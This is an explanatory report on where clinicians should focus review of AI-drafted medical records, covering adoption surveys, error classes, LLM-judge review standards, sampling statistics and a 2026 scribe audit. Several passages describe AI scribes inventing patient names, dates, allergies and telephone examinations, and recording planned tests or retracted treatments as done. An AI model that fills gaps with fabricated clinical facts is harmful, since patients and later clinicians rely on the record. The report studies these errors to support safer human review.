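# Where to spend human review on AI-drafted clinical records: by document and type of error

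## What AI drafts in the medical record and what a reviewer checks it against

Much of a medical record is text that clinicians write, such as visit notes, summaries of hospital stays and medication lists. In the past few years, hospitals and practices have begun to produce first drafts of this text with large language models, programs that learn to generate text from large amounts of existing writing. An ambient scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note from it. Other tools draft the discharge summary, which a hospital issues when a patient leaves, or compile entries for a medication list. A clinician then reads and corrects the draft, which becomes part of the record once they sign it.

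*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, describes the clinician's signature as the usual reassurance about these products, and regulators rely on it too. But clinicians have little time to check drafts. In *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026), a survey of UK general practitioners, 92 of the 141 who used a scribe saw at least 26 patients a day. In simulations reviewed in *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), clinicians needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit one draft note, so 26 notes would take just under two hours. Clinicians already spend up to half of a shift at a computer and up to half of that time on documentation, according to *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*, and scribes were supposed to reduce that time.

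So most reviewers will read some things closely and skim others. What they read closely matters because errors in these drafts differ in how often they occur, how much harm they could do and how easily a reader can see them.

### How many hospitals and doctors use these tools

The broadest recent figures come from an American Hospital Association survey conducted between April and October 2025. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) weights answers from 2,203 hospitals to represent the country. It reports that 73% of hospitals used ambient documentation, 34% used AI to "generate discharge summaries for patients," and 26% used it to summarize charts when a patient moved to another care setting. A year earlier, only 32% of hospitals had generative AI of any kind. The discharge item is loosely worded and may cover plain-language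 summaries for patients as well as the clinical document for the next doctor. The survey had no item on medication lists.

*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) uses installation records to show that 62.6% of US hospitals on Epic had an AI scribe or were putting one in place in June 2025. Epic is the country's largest supplier of electronic records.

A hospital can count as a user when only some of its clinics have the tool, and use by individual doctors is much lower. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of 1,342 physicians reported using AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 30% for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. Vanderbilt University's *enterprise wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) describes a launch to more than 2,400 clinicians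 on one day in January 2025. Ten weeks later, 20.1% of visit notes involved the scribe. Of the 1,003 UK GPs surveyed by Blease and colleagues in August 2025, 14% used an ambient scribe and another 39% intended to. These GPs were volunteers from a doctors' website and may be keener on technology than most.

### The visit note

O'Kane and colleagues describe the scribe's work in five steps. A microphone picks up the consultation. Speech recognition turns the audio into a transcript labelled by speaker. A language model drafts a note from the transcript and, in some products, from details in the patient's existing record. The clinician reviews and approves the draft, and the final text goes into the record. In one comparison of products, the draft note for a 15-minute visit was ready in about a minute.

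Here the source, meaning whatever a reviewer checks the draft against, is the conversation. Some products keep the audio or transcript and others delete them. O'Kane and colleagues describe automatic deletion as the preferred practice where appropriate. After deletion, the reviewer can check the draft only against memory, perhaps after seeing several more patients.

A reviewer can check the note against the transcript if one was kept, but software also produced the transcript, which can contain its own errors. O'Kane and colleagues cite a test on narrated orthodontic records in which one system changed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day to ten minutes. Speech recognition also tends to drop or mishear "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which can be a patient's whole answer to a question. A reviewer who compares the note with such a transcript will find that the two agree, so the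 mistake can be found only from the audio or by a clinician who remembers the exchange.

Sometimes the audio doesn't help a reviewer find an error either, because the note may accurately record what an interpreter got wrong about the patient. In the simulated visits of *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, one scribe carried 11 of 20 interpreter errors into the note and another carried 12.

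When a product also draws on the patient's record, the reviewer needs both the record and the conversation. Fox and colleagues gave their three scribes only the consultation, and the notes included some invented patient identities and dates. A scribe with access to the record would probably have filled those fields correctly, but it could also have added an old drug list that nobody mentioned during the visit.

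### The discharge summary

The next clinician uses a discharge summary to learn what happened in hospital and what still needs doing. It usually contains diagnoses, test results, allergies, medications, a plan and an account of the stay, called the hospital course summary.

In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) describe a drafting tool they built at a group of five London hospitals. They first watched junior doctors write summaries by hand and noted which documents they opened: admission notes, ward-round entries, specialty reviews, operation notes and results. Their software gathers the notes from one hospital stay and removes the types doctors found less informative, including some nursing notes. It puts the rest in date order and passes them with a template to GPT-4, an OpenAI model now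 several generations old. The model writes two sections, the clinical summary and the plan. The doctors who assessed the drafts were mainly asked whether they would sign their name to them.

Some charts exceeded the model's input limit of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For these, the software split the notes into five overlapping pieces, had the model remove repetition from each, and joined the results, so the draft was based on notes a model had already edited. Newer models accept longer inputs, but a person would still need about six hours to read a 128,000-token chart, which is roughly 90,000 words, at ordinary speed.

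The source for a discharge summary is the whole chart, including the notes that the software left out. In the London study, the doctors received only the notes that had gone into the model. That was a fair test of the model but a weaker test of the document, because a fall mentioned only in an excluded nursing note would be missing from both the draft and the notes used to check it. Doctors can also rely less on memory than after a clinic visit, since the one who signs may have met the patient only that morning. Patients in the sample stayed 15 days on average, and Carenzo and colleagues point out that care by several teams makes it hard for any one clinician to know everything that happened.

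### The medication list

Medication reconciliation means comparing a patient's medication lists at a change of care, such as admission or discharge, and resolving the differences. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* (Petch, 2026) divides the work into three tasks. The first is to build a best possible medication history, a list of what the patient actually takes, drawn from more than one source. The second is to compare that list with the hospital's drug orders. The third is to work out whether the prescriber intended each difference and, if not, have the list or the order changed.

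In published research, AI does less of the work on this document than on the other two. Petch reviewed 94 studies from searches that ended in June 2024. All dealt with the medication history, mostly by extracting drug names and doses from clinical notes or by identifying pills in photographs. Two also flagged mismatches between lists. In one, the software compared drugs named in the notes with the discharge prescriptions; in the other, patients confirmed or added to a list that the software had extracted. No study automated the last task, deciding what to do about a mismatch. Commercial products may do more, but without a published evaluation.

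A reviewer can check an AI-drafted medication list against several sources, chiefly the patient, the pharmacy's dispensing records and the prescriptions in the chart, but none of them is reliable alone. Petch notes that records are often incomplete or out of date, that hospitals may lack access to records from elsewhere, and that many patients do not take their drugs as prescribed. For example, the family doctor's list and the pharmacy record may both show a blood pressure tablet that the patient stopped taking in March because it made her dizzy. A draft that matches both records would then be wrong, and the reviewer could find out only by asking her. Patients, however, also forget things or mix up drug names.

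### Four classes of error, and severity

*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025), a study of two commercial scribes, used four classes of error that also suit the other documents. An invented phone call can illustrate them. A patient tells her doctor that she takes 5 mg of ramipril, a blood pressure drug, and that ibuprofen once made her wheeze. They agree on a blood test in two weeks.

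| Class | Definition | In the draft note of this call |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Something the source establishes and the document should contain but does not | No mention of the reaction to ibuprofen |
| Addition | Content with no basis in the source | "Lungs clear", though nobody listened to her chest |
| Wrong output | Content that has a basis in the source but is recorded incorrectly | Ramipril 10 mg |
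| Misplaced text | Irrelevant content, or correct content under the wrong heading | The blood test appears under past history instead of the plan |

Other researchers classify errors differently. Many call additions hallucinations or confabulations. O'Kane and colleagues use only two categories, hallucinations and omissions. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a test of software that drafts medication histories from video, uses "commission" for any incorrect content. Its examples include a 145 mg tablet that the software recorded as 160 mg and a prawn allergy that it recorded as "nil known". Both are wrong outputs under the table's categories.

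Some errors fit more than one class. In one telephone consultation in the audit by Fox and colleagues, the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the draft included a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. A reviewer could class this as misplaced text, because the description came from the conversation, or as an addition, because no examination took place. Either way, a later reader would mistake the patient's account for a clinician's observation.

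An error's class describes what went wrong with the text, and its severity is how much harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Severity has to be judged separately, as Fox and colleagues did with a written clinical rubric, because an omission can be a missing remark about the weather or a missing drug reaction. On average, the classes differ in severity. O'Kane and colleagues report that 44% of hallucinated sentences were major, meaning that they could change diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, against 16.7% of omissions. But omissions were more numerous, and a reviewer who looked only for hallucinations would leave the major ones in the record.

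### Why some errors are easier to see

The note states ramipril 10 mg in a known place, so a reviewer who doubts the dose, or who routinely checks every dose, can check it against one line of the source. Nothing in the note shows that the ibuprofen reaction is missing, because the note reads well without it. To find the omission, the reviewer has to go through everything the patient said and check whether each item belongs in the note and is there. That means replaying or recalling the conversation for a visit, or reading the chart for a hospital stay.

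Biro explains the difference by arguing that clinicians can spot an addition or a wrong output by recognizing a problem in the text, but must recall the encounter to spot an omission, which gets harder if they review notes after seeing several more patients. This is plausible, but Biro's study counted errors in drafts and did not measure how many of each type a busy clinician would notice.

Additions are visible but can take a long time to disprove. If the draft note of a phone call includes a chest exam, the doctor who made the call knows at once that she never listened to the patient's chest. A doctor who finds an unfamiliar scan result in the summary of a 15-day stay can confirm it quickly if it is real, but if it is invented, she has to search the whole chart to show that nothing supports it. With misplaced text, each sentence may be correct on its own, so the reviewer has to notice that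 it is in the wrong place.

The catch rate is the share of a draft's errors that a reviewer finds and corrects. If a draft contains five errors and the reviewer fixes three, the catch rate is 60%. Calculating it requires a count of the errors the reviewer missed, which isn't available in everyday use. In the survey by Blease and colleagues, 81 of the 141 scribe users said they corrected errors often or almost always, but nobody knows how many they missed.

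Automation bias and vigilance decrement can make reviewers catch fewer errors, even when they have the source at hand. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. *AI Scribes in Health Care* (Leung, 2025) lists it among the risks of these tools. For example, a doctor who remembers a dose of 5 mg might see 10 mg in a tidy note and assume she misremembered. Vigilance decrement is the fall in detection as a person keeps watching for rare events. The same doctor might miss a wrong dose in the twenty-sixth note of the morning that she would have caught in the first.

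## How to count errors before deciding where to review

Calculating a catch rate requires knowing how many errors the drafts contained, and published studies differ widely in the errors they report. Fox and colleagues collected the share of errors that earlier audits had classed as omissions. It was 54% for one of the two products that Biro tested, 83% for the other, and 86.3% in a study of notes that ChatGPT-4 drafted from transcripts. In Fox and colleagues' own audit, it was 23.1%. An organisation that planned around the 86.3% figure would have its clinicians search for missing facts, while one that planned around the 23.1% figure would have them check doses and look for invented findings.

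Products differ, as Biro's two show, but researchers also differ in the unit they count and in their review standard, the rule a reviewer applies in deciding whether something counts as an error. *Validating Digital Scribes* (Kerimoğlu, Notermans and colleagues, 2026), a review of studies that tested these products, found no study that used an established, published validation framework. NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate but, according to Fox and colleagues, sets no standard for producing one.

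### The same suspected errors under four standards

Fox and colleagues measured how much the standard matters. In the first stage of their audit, Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, went through every note twelve times and flagged possible errors. It rated 5,898 of them important enough to pass on. In the second stage, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each tried to refute every suspected error, using the full note and transcript. A third model decided when the two disagreed.

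The researchers took 115 of their 565 notes, which carried 1,295 suspected errors, and reran Claude Opus 5 on them with a more lenient instruction. Under the original instruction, the model had to refute a suspected error if it could defend the note at all, or if it was uncertain. Acceptable defences included paraphrase, normal documentation habits, justified clinical inference and clinical unimportance. Under the lenient instruction, the model had to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the text corrected before it entered the record, "even if it is minor, arguable, or a matter of documentation practice". The evidence and all other settings stayed the same.

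| Reviewer and instruction | Suspected errors upheld (of 1,295) | Notes with at least one (of 115) | Upheld errors per note | Omissions as a share of upheld errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 121 (9.3%) | 32 (27.8%) | 1.05 | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 230 (17.8%) | 63 (54.8%) | 2.00 | 33.9% |
| Both, with a third model for splits, strict | 134 (10.3%) | 32 (27.8%) | 1.17 | 23.9% |
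| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 111 (96.5%) | 8.90 | 28.2% |

Changing only the instruction made Claude Opus 5 switch its verdict on 902 suspected errors, always from refuted to upheld. Switching to GPT-5.5 under the strict instruction had a smaller effect but still doubled the number of notes counted as having an error. Adding a second model and a tiebreak to Claude Opus 5 changed the share of suspected errors upheld by one percentage point.

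None of the four rows gives the true rate, because nobody had an independent list of the real errors. The strict panel rejected 13 suspected errors that it had rated highly important. Two clinicians, working separately, judged all 13 to be genuine, which suggests that doctors apply a standard closer to the lenient one. But these clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw in these checks, so they may have tended to agree with whatever was flagged.

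### Why strict counts favour errors that are easy to check

A strict reviewer looks for a reason to accept the note as written, and for some types of error there is nearly always one. If the patient said 5 mg and the note lists 10 mg, the reviewer has no such reason. If the note omits that ibuprofen made the patient wheeze, the reviewer can argue that the fact was unimportant, that this kind of note doesn't need it, or that it appears elsewhere. Across the whole audit, Fox and colleagues' panel upheld 32.2% of suspected wrong doses and values and 24.6% of suspected fabrications, but only 6.1% of suspected omissions and 5.2% of suspected misplaced text.

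GPT-5.5 then re-read 40 of the refused omissions and gave a reason for each refusal. It judged 17 of the facts unimportant and nine unnecessary in that kind of note. It labelled three as real omissions that the panel should have upheld, but a physician on the research team, who reviewed those three without seeing the label, considered all three refusals fair. One supposed fact was not in the transcript, and the other ten facts appeared elsewhere in the note. Whether those ten are errors depends on how people read the record. For example, a doctor who looks only at the allergy field will miss a drug reaction mentioned in the middle of the history.

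Changing the reviewers' instructions affected the count of misplaced text more than that of any other error type. In the 115-note sample, the strict panel upheld 4.3% of reported cases and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. A reviewer whose job is to excuse errors can easily excuse a blood test filed under past history, but most clinicians would still move it to the plan.

A strict count affects decisions about where to review because it makes omissions look rarer than they would if all classes of error were judged by the same standard. If the panel had upheld the 1,284 suspected omissions at the same rate as suspected fabrications, it would have kept about 315 instead of 78, and omissions would have been the largest class in the audit.

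The strict panel also rejected 1,697 suspected errors that it had itself rated highly important, so a strict standard doesn't remove only minor errors. It is better to count leniently first and grade severity afterwards. In the experiment, the lenient reviewer kept every error that the strict panel upheld, and anyone who wants a shorter list can drop the low-severity errors.

### Two comparisons from vendors' research teams

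*Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) comes from the research group of Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software. The group used an LLM judge (a second language model that compares a draft with its source and flags problems) on notes from 100 consultations. The mean hallucination rate was 35.2% when the judge had to flag every claim not stated outright in the conversation, but 9.1% when it could accept paraphrase and reasonable medical inference, close to the 10.4% from human annotators. These are probably shares of the claims in a note, not shares of notes, because the paper describes classifying claims one at a time.

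The first judge flagged some text that was plainly correct, such as lisinopril, which it marked as a hallucination because the patient had used the brand name, Zestril. Other cases are harder to classify. The second judge accepted "Consider GI referral if symptoms persist" because guidelines recommend it, though the doctor never mentioned it. It also accepted "Alert, in no acute distress", although nobody in the consultation said so. A hospital could reasonably count both as additions, since a later reader will take the first as the doctor's plan and the second as the doctor's observation.

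The second judge also had a database of medical terms and drug names that the first lacked, so the new definition may not account for the whole drop. The judge and the annotators may also have flagged different claims, even though their averages were similar.

Fox and colleagues also cite *Quality, consistency, and clinical safety of AI-generated versus clinician-written clinical notes*, a 2026 preprint by Bergman, Liu and colleagues, who all work for the vendor they evaluated. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, and clinicians working without it found errors in 6.2% of the same notes. We can't tell from the two percentages alone whether the clinicians missed most of the errors or the automated reviewer flagged things that no clinician would correct.

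Vendors benefit from a low error rate, which is a reason to check which of their figures they advertise. Fox and colleagues also have a commercial interest, since they build evaluation tools, but they published their instructions and their verdict on every suspected error, so others can repeat the count.

### How far reviewers agree

Simple percentages overstate agreement when most verdicts are the same. The two strict models in the audit by Fox and colleagues agreed on 86.2% of the 5,898 suspected errors. One rejected 90.6% of them and the other 81.3%. Two reviewers who rejected errors at those rates at random would agree about 75.4% of the time (0.906 × 0.813 for shared rejections plus 0.094 × 0.187 for shared acceptances). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here that is 10.8 percentage points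 out of 24.6, or 0.44, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

In *Are automated documentation-error judges fit to measure ambient AI scribes?*, a second preprint that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians did worse when they decided whether flagged errors were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance differently but is read on the same scale. Three of the preprint's four authors also wrote the vendor preprint with the 24.4% and 6.2% figures.

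Agreement can also be low when reviewers rate the overall quality of notes. *AI-Assisted Clinical Documentation in Routine Danish General Practice* used blinded outside assessors and urges caution about their results because the assessors agreed so poorly. Fox and colleagues report a correlation of 0.07 between raters on 220 emergency department notes that Walker and colleagues had rated twice in 2017.

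Reviewers have agreed more closely on severity, at least when they had a written scale. Two clinicians graded 32 confirmed errors from the scribe audit. They matched the grade already assigned in 25 cases and were never more than one grade off. In the other seven, one clinician always graded higher and the other always lower, so a hospital with a single grader could get a baseline that is consistently too harsh or too mild.

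### Per note, per sentence, per element or per case

Even under the same standard, error rates with different denominators are not interchangeable. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, omissions were 23.1% of upheld errors, and 15.4% of notes contained at least one. Other studies they cite report errors in 26.3% of note elements or an average of 23.6 errors per case.

In the largest sentence-level study, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors annotated 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. Fox and colleagues report that the doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of them, which converts to about 191 sentences.

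A hallucination rate of 1.47% of note sentences doesn't determine how many notes contain a hallucination. With 20 sentences per note, the share would be 29% if every hallucinated sentence were in a different note (20 × 1.47%), 26% if the hallucinated sentences fell at random, and 1.5% if they filled entire notes. Longer notes would raise the first two figures. The same study's omission rate, 3.45%, is a share of transcript sentences, so it can't be meaningfully added to the 1.47%.

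The numerator needs a definition too. Fox and colleagues upheld 618 errors, or 1.09 per note, but their twelve searches often found the same mistake more than once. After grouping errors that a single correction would fix, they estimated about 265 distinct ones, or 0.47 per note. The share of notes with at least one error was 31.3% either way.

Some published figures are accuracy ratings, not error rates. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians rated the accuracy of 494 of their own AI notes, and more than four in five notes got a 4 or 5 out of 5. But 218 notes got a 4, and that score could reflect either a wrong dose or a clumsy phrase.

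### Steps for a local baseline

To decide where to focus its review, an organisation needs to know the number of distinct errors per document, by class and severity, and the share of documents with at least one serious error. It has to save the software's drafts before any clinician edits them, and count the errors in those saved drafts.

The rules come first. The four classes from the invented phone call will do for most documents. For severity, Fox and colleagues used three grades: critical errors would plausibly change clinical action or safety, supporting errors make the record worse without changing what happens next, and peripheral errors have no plausible consequence. The organisation should also write down its decisions on cases that reviewers will argue about:

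- Does a fact count as present if it is in the wrong section? Counting it as misplaced text keeps it visible without calling it an omission.
- How much inference may the draft contain? In a sample note printed by Vachhani and colleagues, a patient who said he had smoked for about fifteen years acquired a "15 pack-year history", which assumes a pack a day. One workable rule accepts medical wording and diagnoses that the conversation clearly supports, but counts any quantity, examination finding or action that nobody mentioned.
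- If the same wrong dose appears in the history and the plan, is that one error or two? One is better for this purpose, because a reviewer who notices it will normally fix both.

The next step is to draw a random sample of the documents that clinicians produce with the tool, sampling visit notes, discharge summaries and medication lists separately. The mix of visits strongly affects the overall error rate. Across the four sets of consultations that Fox and colleagues used, the share of notes with an upheld error ran from 13.5% to 43.4%, so their overall figure depends on how many consultations came from each set. If telephone calls are a third of a clinic's work, they should be a third of its sample, or the organisation should weight the results to match. Counting errors under the same rules in a few dozen notes that clinicians wrote themselves would show whether the drafts are worse than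 the notes they replaced, a comparison the scribe audit did not include.

Two reviewers should then independently check each document against its source. For visit notes, this means keeping the recordings of the sampled visits, with any permission required, even if the product normally deletes them. To find omissions, the reviewers should list the important facts from the source before they read the draft. Otherwise the draft will influence their view of what the visit was about. They should then compare lists, settle differences with a third person, and report how often they agreed before that discussion.

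The overlap between the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. If one finds 40 errors, the other finds 35, and 28 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 35 / 28 = 50. Together they found 47, so about three remain. The estimate assumes that one reviewer's misses are unrelated to the other's. If some errors are hard for everyone to see, the real total is higher.

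One reviewer would need about 29 hours to replay 115 visits of 15 minutes each. In the scribe audit, one clinician needed a median of two minutes to judge an error someone else had already found, and nearly 14 minutes for a missing diagnosis that required reading the whole transcript. Software is much cheaper: Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on model calls for all 565 notes. But their method sends complete transcripts to two outside companies, and LLM judges are poor at detecting omissions. Software can therefore add to the reviewers' lists but should not replace them.

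### How many documents to check

A sample can miss rare errors entirely. If reviewers check 100 notes and find no serious errors, the true rate could still be 3%, since a sample of 100 would then contain none about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). By the usual 95% convention, the result rules out only rates above roughly 3%. For a GP who writes 26 notes a day, 3% would mean about four serious errors a week. When a sample contains no errors, the upper limit on the rate is roughly three divided by the number of documents checked, so it takes 300 error-free notes to lower the limit to 1%.

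When the sample does contain errors, the measured rate needs an interval, which is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The strict panel in the experiment flagged 32 of 115 notes, or 27.8%, with a 95% interval of 20.5% to 36.6%. The approximate margin is 1.96 × √(0.278 × 0.722 / 115), or about 8 points each way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many notes, about 460. Fox and colleagues warn that 115 notes are too few to distinguish two products whose rates differ by ten points. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 28% and 38% takes about 340 notes from each product.

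Error rates for single classes are even less certain, yet review time is allocated using these rates. If six of the 115 notes contained a wrong dose, the rate would be 5.2%, with an interval from 2.4% to 10.9%. An organisation with time for only one sample of that size can estimate how often its drafts contain errors, but it shouldn't move review from one class to another over a difference of two or three notes.

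These calculations also assume that the items are independent, but errors from the same consultation often share a cause, such as a poor recording. Claude Opus 5 upheld 9.3% of suspected errors under the strict instruction. The interval for that figure was 7.9% to 11.1% if every error was treated as independent, and 6.0% to 12.9% once Fox and colleagues allowed for links between errors from the same consultation. Notes by the same doctor may also be alike, so 115 notes from 40 doctors are a better baseline than 115 notes from four.

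## Errors in notes drafted by ambient scribes

The audit by Fox and colleagues tested scribes as they were in the summer of 2026, so it is the best available guide to the errors that clinicians face now. Most other detailed counts come from products of 2024 or early 2025, and one comes from a 2023 model. Those error rates are out of date because the models and the products built on them have changed. The kinds of error have changed less, and several examples from 2024 resemble errors in the 2026 audit.

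### How many notes contain an error

Fox and colleagues tested three commercial scribes, which they call Scribes A, B and C, on 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were recordings of UK primary care consultations between real clinicians and actors playing patients, 45 were US outpatient encounters from a public dataset, and 40 were scenarios written by the researchers, who planted details that scribes tend to mishandle in 30 of them. Scribes B and C were given replayed audio. Scribe A was given transcripts and produced a note in each of two templates for every consultation, so it accounts for 282 of the 565 notes.

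The strict panel upheld at least one error in 177 notes (31.3%), and as many as 18 in a single note. Two clinicians checked separate samples of the upheld errors and between them agreed with 32 of 33. The share of notes with an upheld error was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for Scribe B and 42.3% for Scribe C, but these rates aren't a fair comparison because Scribe A never had to recognize speech.

None of the three products had a patient record to draw on. A record would probably have prevented the invented identities and dates. When those errors are excluded, 24.8% of notes had an error, and a different product performed worst.

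These figures don't measure how often scribes make errors in a working clinic, because no live patients took part and the researchers chose the mix of consultations. The researchers also didn't compare the products' notes with clinicians' own, so we can't tell from the audit whether scribes do worse than clinicians. Their strict review standard keeps the error total low, particularly for omissions.

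*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful figures for live visits. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis volunteered to try a scribe and produced 7,545 notes with it. They rated 356 of the drafts, all from their own visits, and reported omissions in 18%, hallucinations in 11.5% and "accidental inclusions" in 9.3%. An accidental inclusion is something that came up in the visit but that the scribe got wrong, credited to the wrong person or should have left out.

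The physicians also rated, from 0 to 5, how much harm each error could do if left uncorrected. In 19 drafts (5.3%), at least one error scored 4 or 5. These errors included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient who didn't have it. At a rate of 5.3%, a GP who writes 26 notes a day would get more than one draft a day with a serious error. The 95% interval is 3.4% to 8.2%, and even the lower end would mean nearly one a day.

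About a third of the drafts had some fault, which is close to the 31.3% in the 2026 audit, though probably by coincidence. The physicians relied on memory, typically about four hours after the visit, so they would have missed errors about anything they had forgotten, which lowers the count. They also had no panel to reject debatable errors, which raises it. Clinicians who audited their own notes in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also found hallucinations and omissions infrequent, but their count has the same weakness.

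### What goes wrong in each part of the note

Of the 618 errors that the panel upheld, Fox and colleagues classed 33.5% as wrong outputs, 29.3% as additions, 23.1% as omissions and 7.4% as misplaced text. They could not classify the other 6.6%. They then used software to group errors with similar descriptions, which produced 17 groups. The table lists the five largest groups and three others that affect the plan or the record of treatment.

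| Group of errors | Upheld errors | Consultations | Panel rated highly important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication missing or wrong | 111 | 33 | 64% |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | 53% |
| Stated diagnosis missing | 53 | 22 | 98% |
| "Yesterday" and similar turned into a calendar date | 44 | 17 | 5% |
| History written up as an examination | 42 | 10 | 79% |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | 66% |
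| Options recorded as prescriptions or orders | 14 | 4 | 93% |
| Retracted treatment recorded as given | 11 | 1 | 45% |

These counts include repeats (the 42 examination errors include about 13 distinct ones), so the number of consultations affected is a better guide to how widespread a problem is.

**Allergies and medication.** In one consultation, the clinician told the patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day. Scribe B's note had "500mg up to four times daily", which is half the maximum dose. In another, Scribe C replaced the ibuprofen that a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.

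Scribes made three kinds of error in the allergy field. Sometimes the scribe left out the patient's answer. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer was inaudible and Scribe B recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* (Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues, 2026) describes a third kind, from a test of two scribes by specialists at a Veterans Health Administration simulation center in February 2025. One specialist found "none" under allergies, though nobody had asked about them. "None" suggests that the patient was asked, so a clinician is less likely to ask than if the field were blank.

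**Identity and dates.** When one patient's name was inaudible, Scribe C called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. When another patient said that the pain had started yesterday, it wrote "August 9, 2026", calculating the date from the day of the test. The products filled these gaps with something specific instead of marking them as unknown, so the same could happen with any other detail that the audio leaves unclear, even in a product with access to the record. The researchers didn't count how often a scribe marked a gap.

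**Diagnosis.** A clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but Scribe A's note recorded the advice that followed and left out the diagnosis. All 53 errors of this kind came from Scribe A, in both of its templates, so the cause is probably how that product structures notes. Specialists in the study by Brunner and colleagues complained of the opposite problem. For example, a neurologist who was considering several diagnoses got a note that named only multiple sclerosis.

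**Examination.** Scribes B and C recorded physical findings for telephone consultations, such as a rash that the patient had only described. The transcripts of ten consultations with these errors show that no examination took place. We don't know how many other remote consultations the audit included, so we can't calculate an error rate. In a related group of errors, notes listed measurements taken at home among the clinic's own observations. One was a temperature, which the scribe also changed to 13.7°C.

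The examination section can also leave out findings, since a scribe records only what people say aloud. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in nursing at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that findings a clinician notices but doesn't mention are systematically underrepresented. An auditor who compares the note with the recording won't notice that these findings are missing, because they aren't in the recording either. Only the clinician who examined the patient can add them.

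**Plans and treatment.** One clinician told a patient to arrange an ECG with reception, but Scribe C's note recorded the test as done in the clinic that day. A colleague who reads that note has no reason to check whether the test took place. In another consultation, the clinician offered a choice of two antibiotics, and the note listed two prescriptions.

The clinician proposed a thumb splint, said at once that it was a mistake and chose an arm brace instead, but Scribes A and B both recorded the splint as applied. Fox and colleagues could not fit this error into any published category, because the scribes neither invented the splint nor reversed a denial. All 11 upheld errors came from that one consultation and amount to about two distinct errors. They show that scribes can make this kind of error, but not how often.

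Older studies also found serious errors in the plan. Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues recorded where in the note each hallucination appeared, and reported major hallucinations as 21% in the plan, 10.5% in the assessment and 5.2% in the symptoms section. They don't say what these are percentages of, but the figures match 40, 20 and 10 of all 191 hallucinations. If so, nearly half of the 84 major hallucinations were in the plan. Many of the hallucinations in the plan contradicted something said in the consultation.

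The sections that need the closest reading depend partly on the product. Of the five largest groups of errors in the 2026 audit, only medication and identity errors came from all three scribes. Scribe A did not invent dates or telephone examinations, but it dropped diagnoses in a way that Scribes B and C did not.

### Omissions in the older tests

Earlier studies found far more omissions. Biro had medical residents read out scripts based on 11 real outpatient visits while one of two scribes listened, then had them mark the errors in the 44 drafts. This work dates from 2024 or earlier. The residents found 127 errors in 31 drafts, an average of 3.0 per draft for one product and 2.8 for the other. The totals were nearly the same, but the mix was not:

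| Class | Product A (66 errors) | Product B (61 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 83% | 54% |
| Addition | 4% | 11% |
| Wrong output | 6% | 10% |
| Misplaced text | 6% | 25% |

These are different products from Scribes A and B in the 2026 audit. A clinic that switched from the first of these products to the second would have about as many errors, but its clinicians would have fewer missing facts to recall and more irrelevant text to delete. The study did not grade severity, so we can't tell which product was safer.

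Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, tested four commercial scribes and a free one between December 2024 and February 2025. They played recordings of 14 simulated visits in a quiet room and checked each note against a list of the facts it should contain. On average, 26.3% of those facts were missing or wrong; the figure was 16.7% for the best product and 46.1% for the free one. Omissions made up 76.3% of the errors. The average note had 16.4 errors, 3.0 of which could have caused moderate or severe harm.

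All five scribes got the same 35.8% of the facts right and the same 4.3% wrong. The remaining 60% depended on the product, so a list of one scribe's errors is a poor guide to what another will miss.

Mishearing seems to explain only a minority of these errors. The four products that supplied transcripts made 13.9 transcription errors per visit, and about a fifth of those, or around three per note, affected the note. The average note had 16.4 errors, so most must have arisen later, when the language model wrote the note. But Anderson and colleagues traced many of the medication errors to the transcript. Those errors probably occurred because drug names are hard to recognize.

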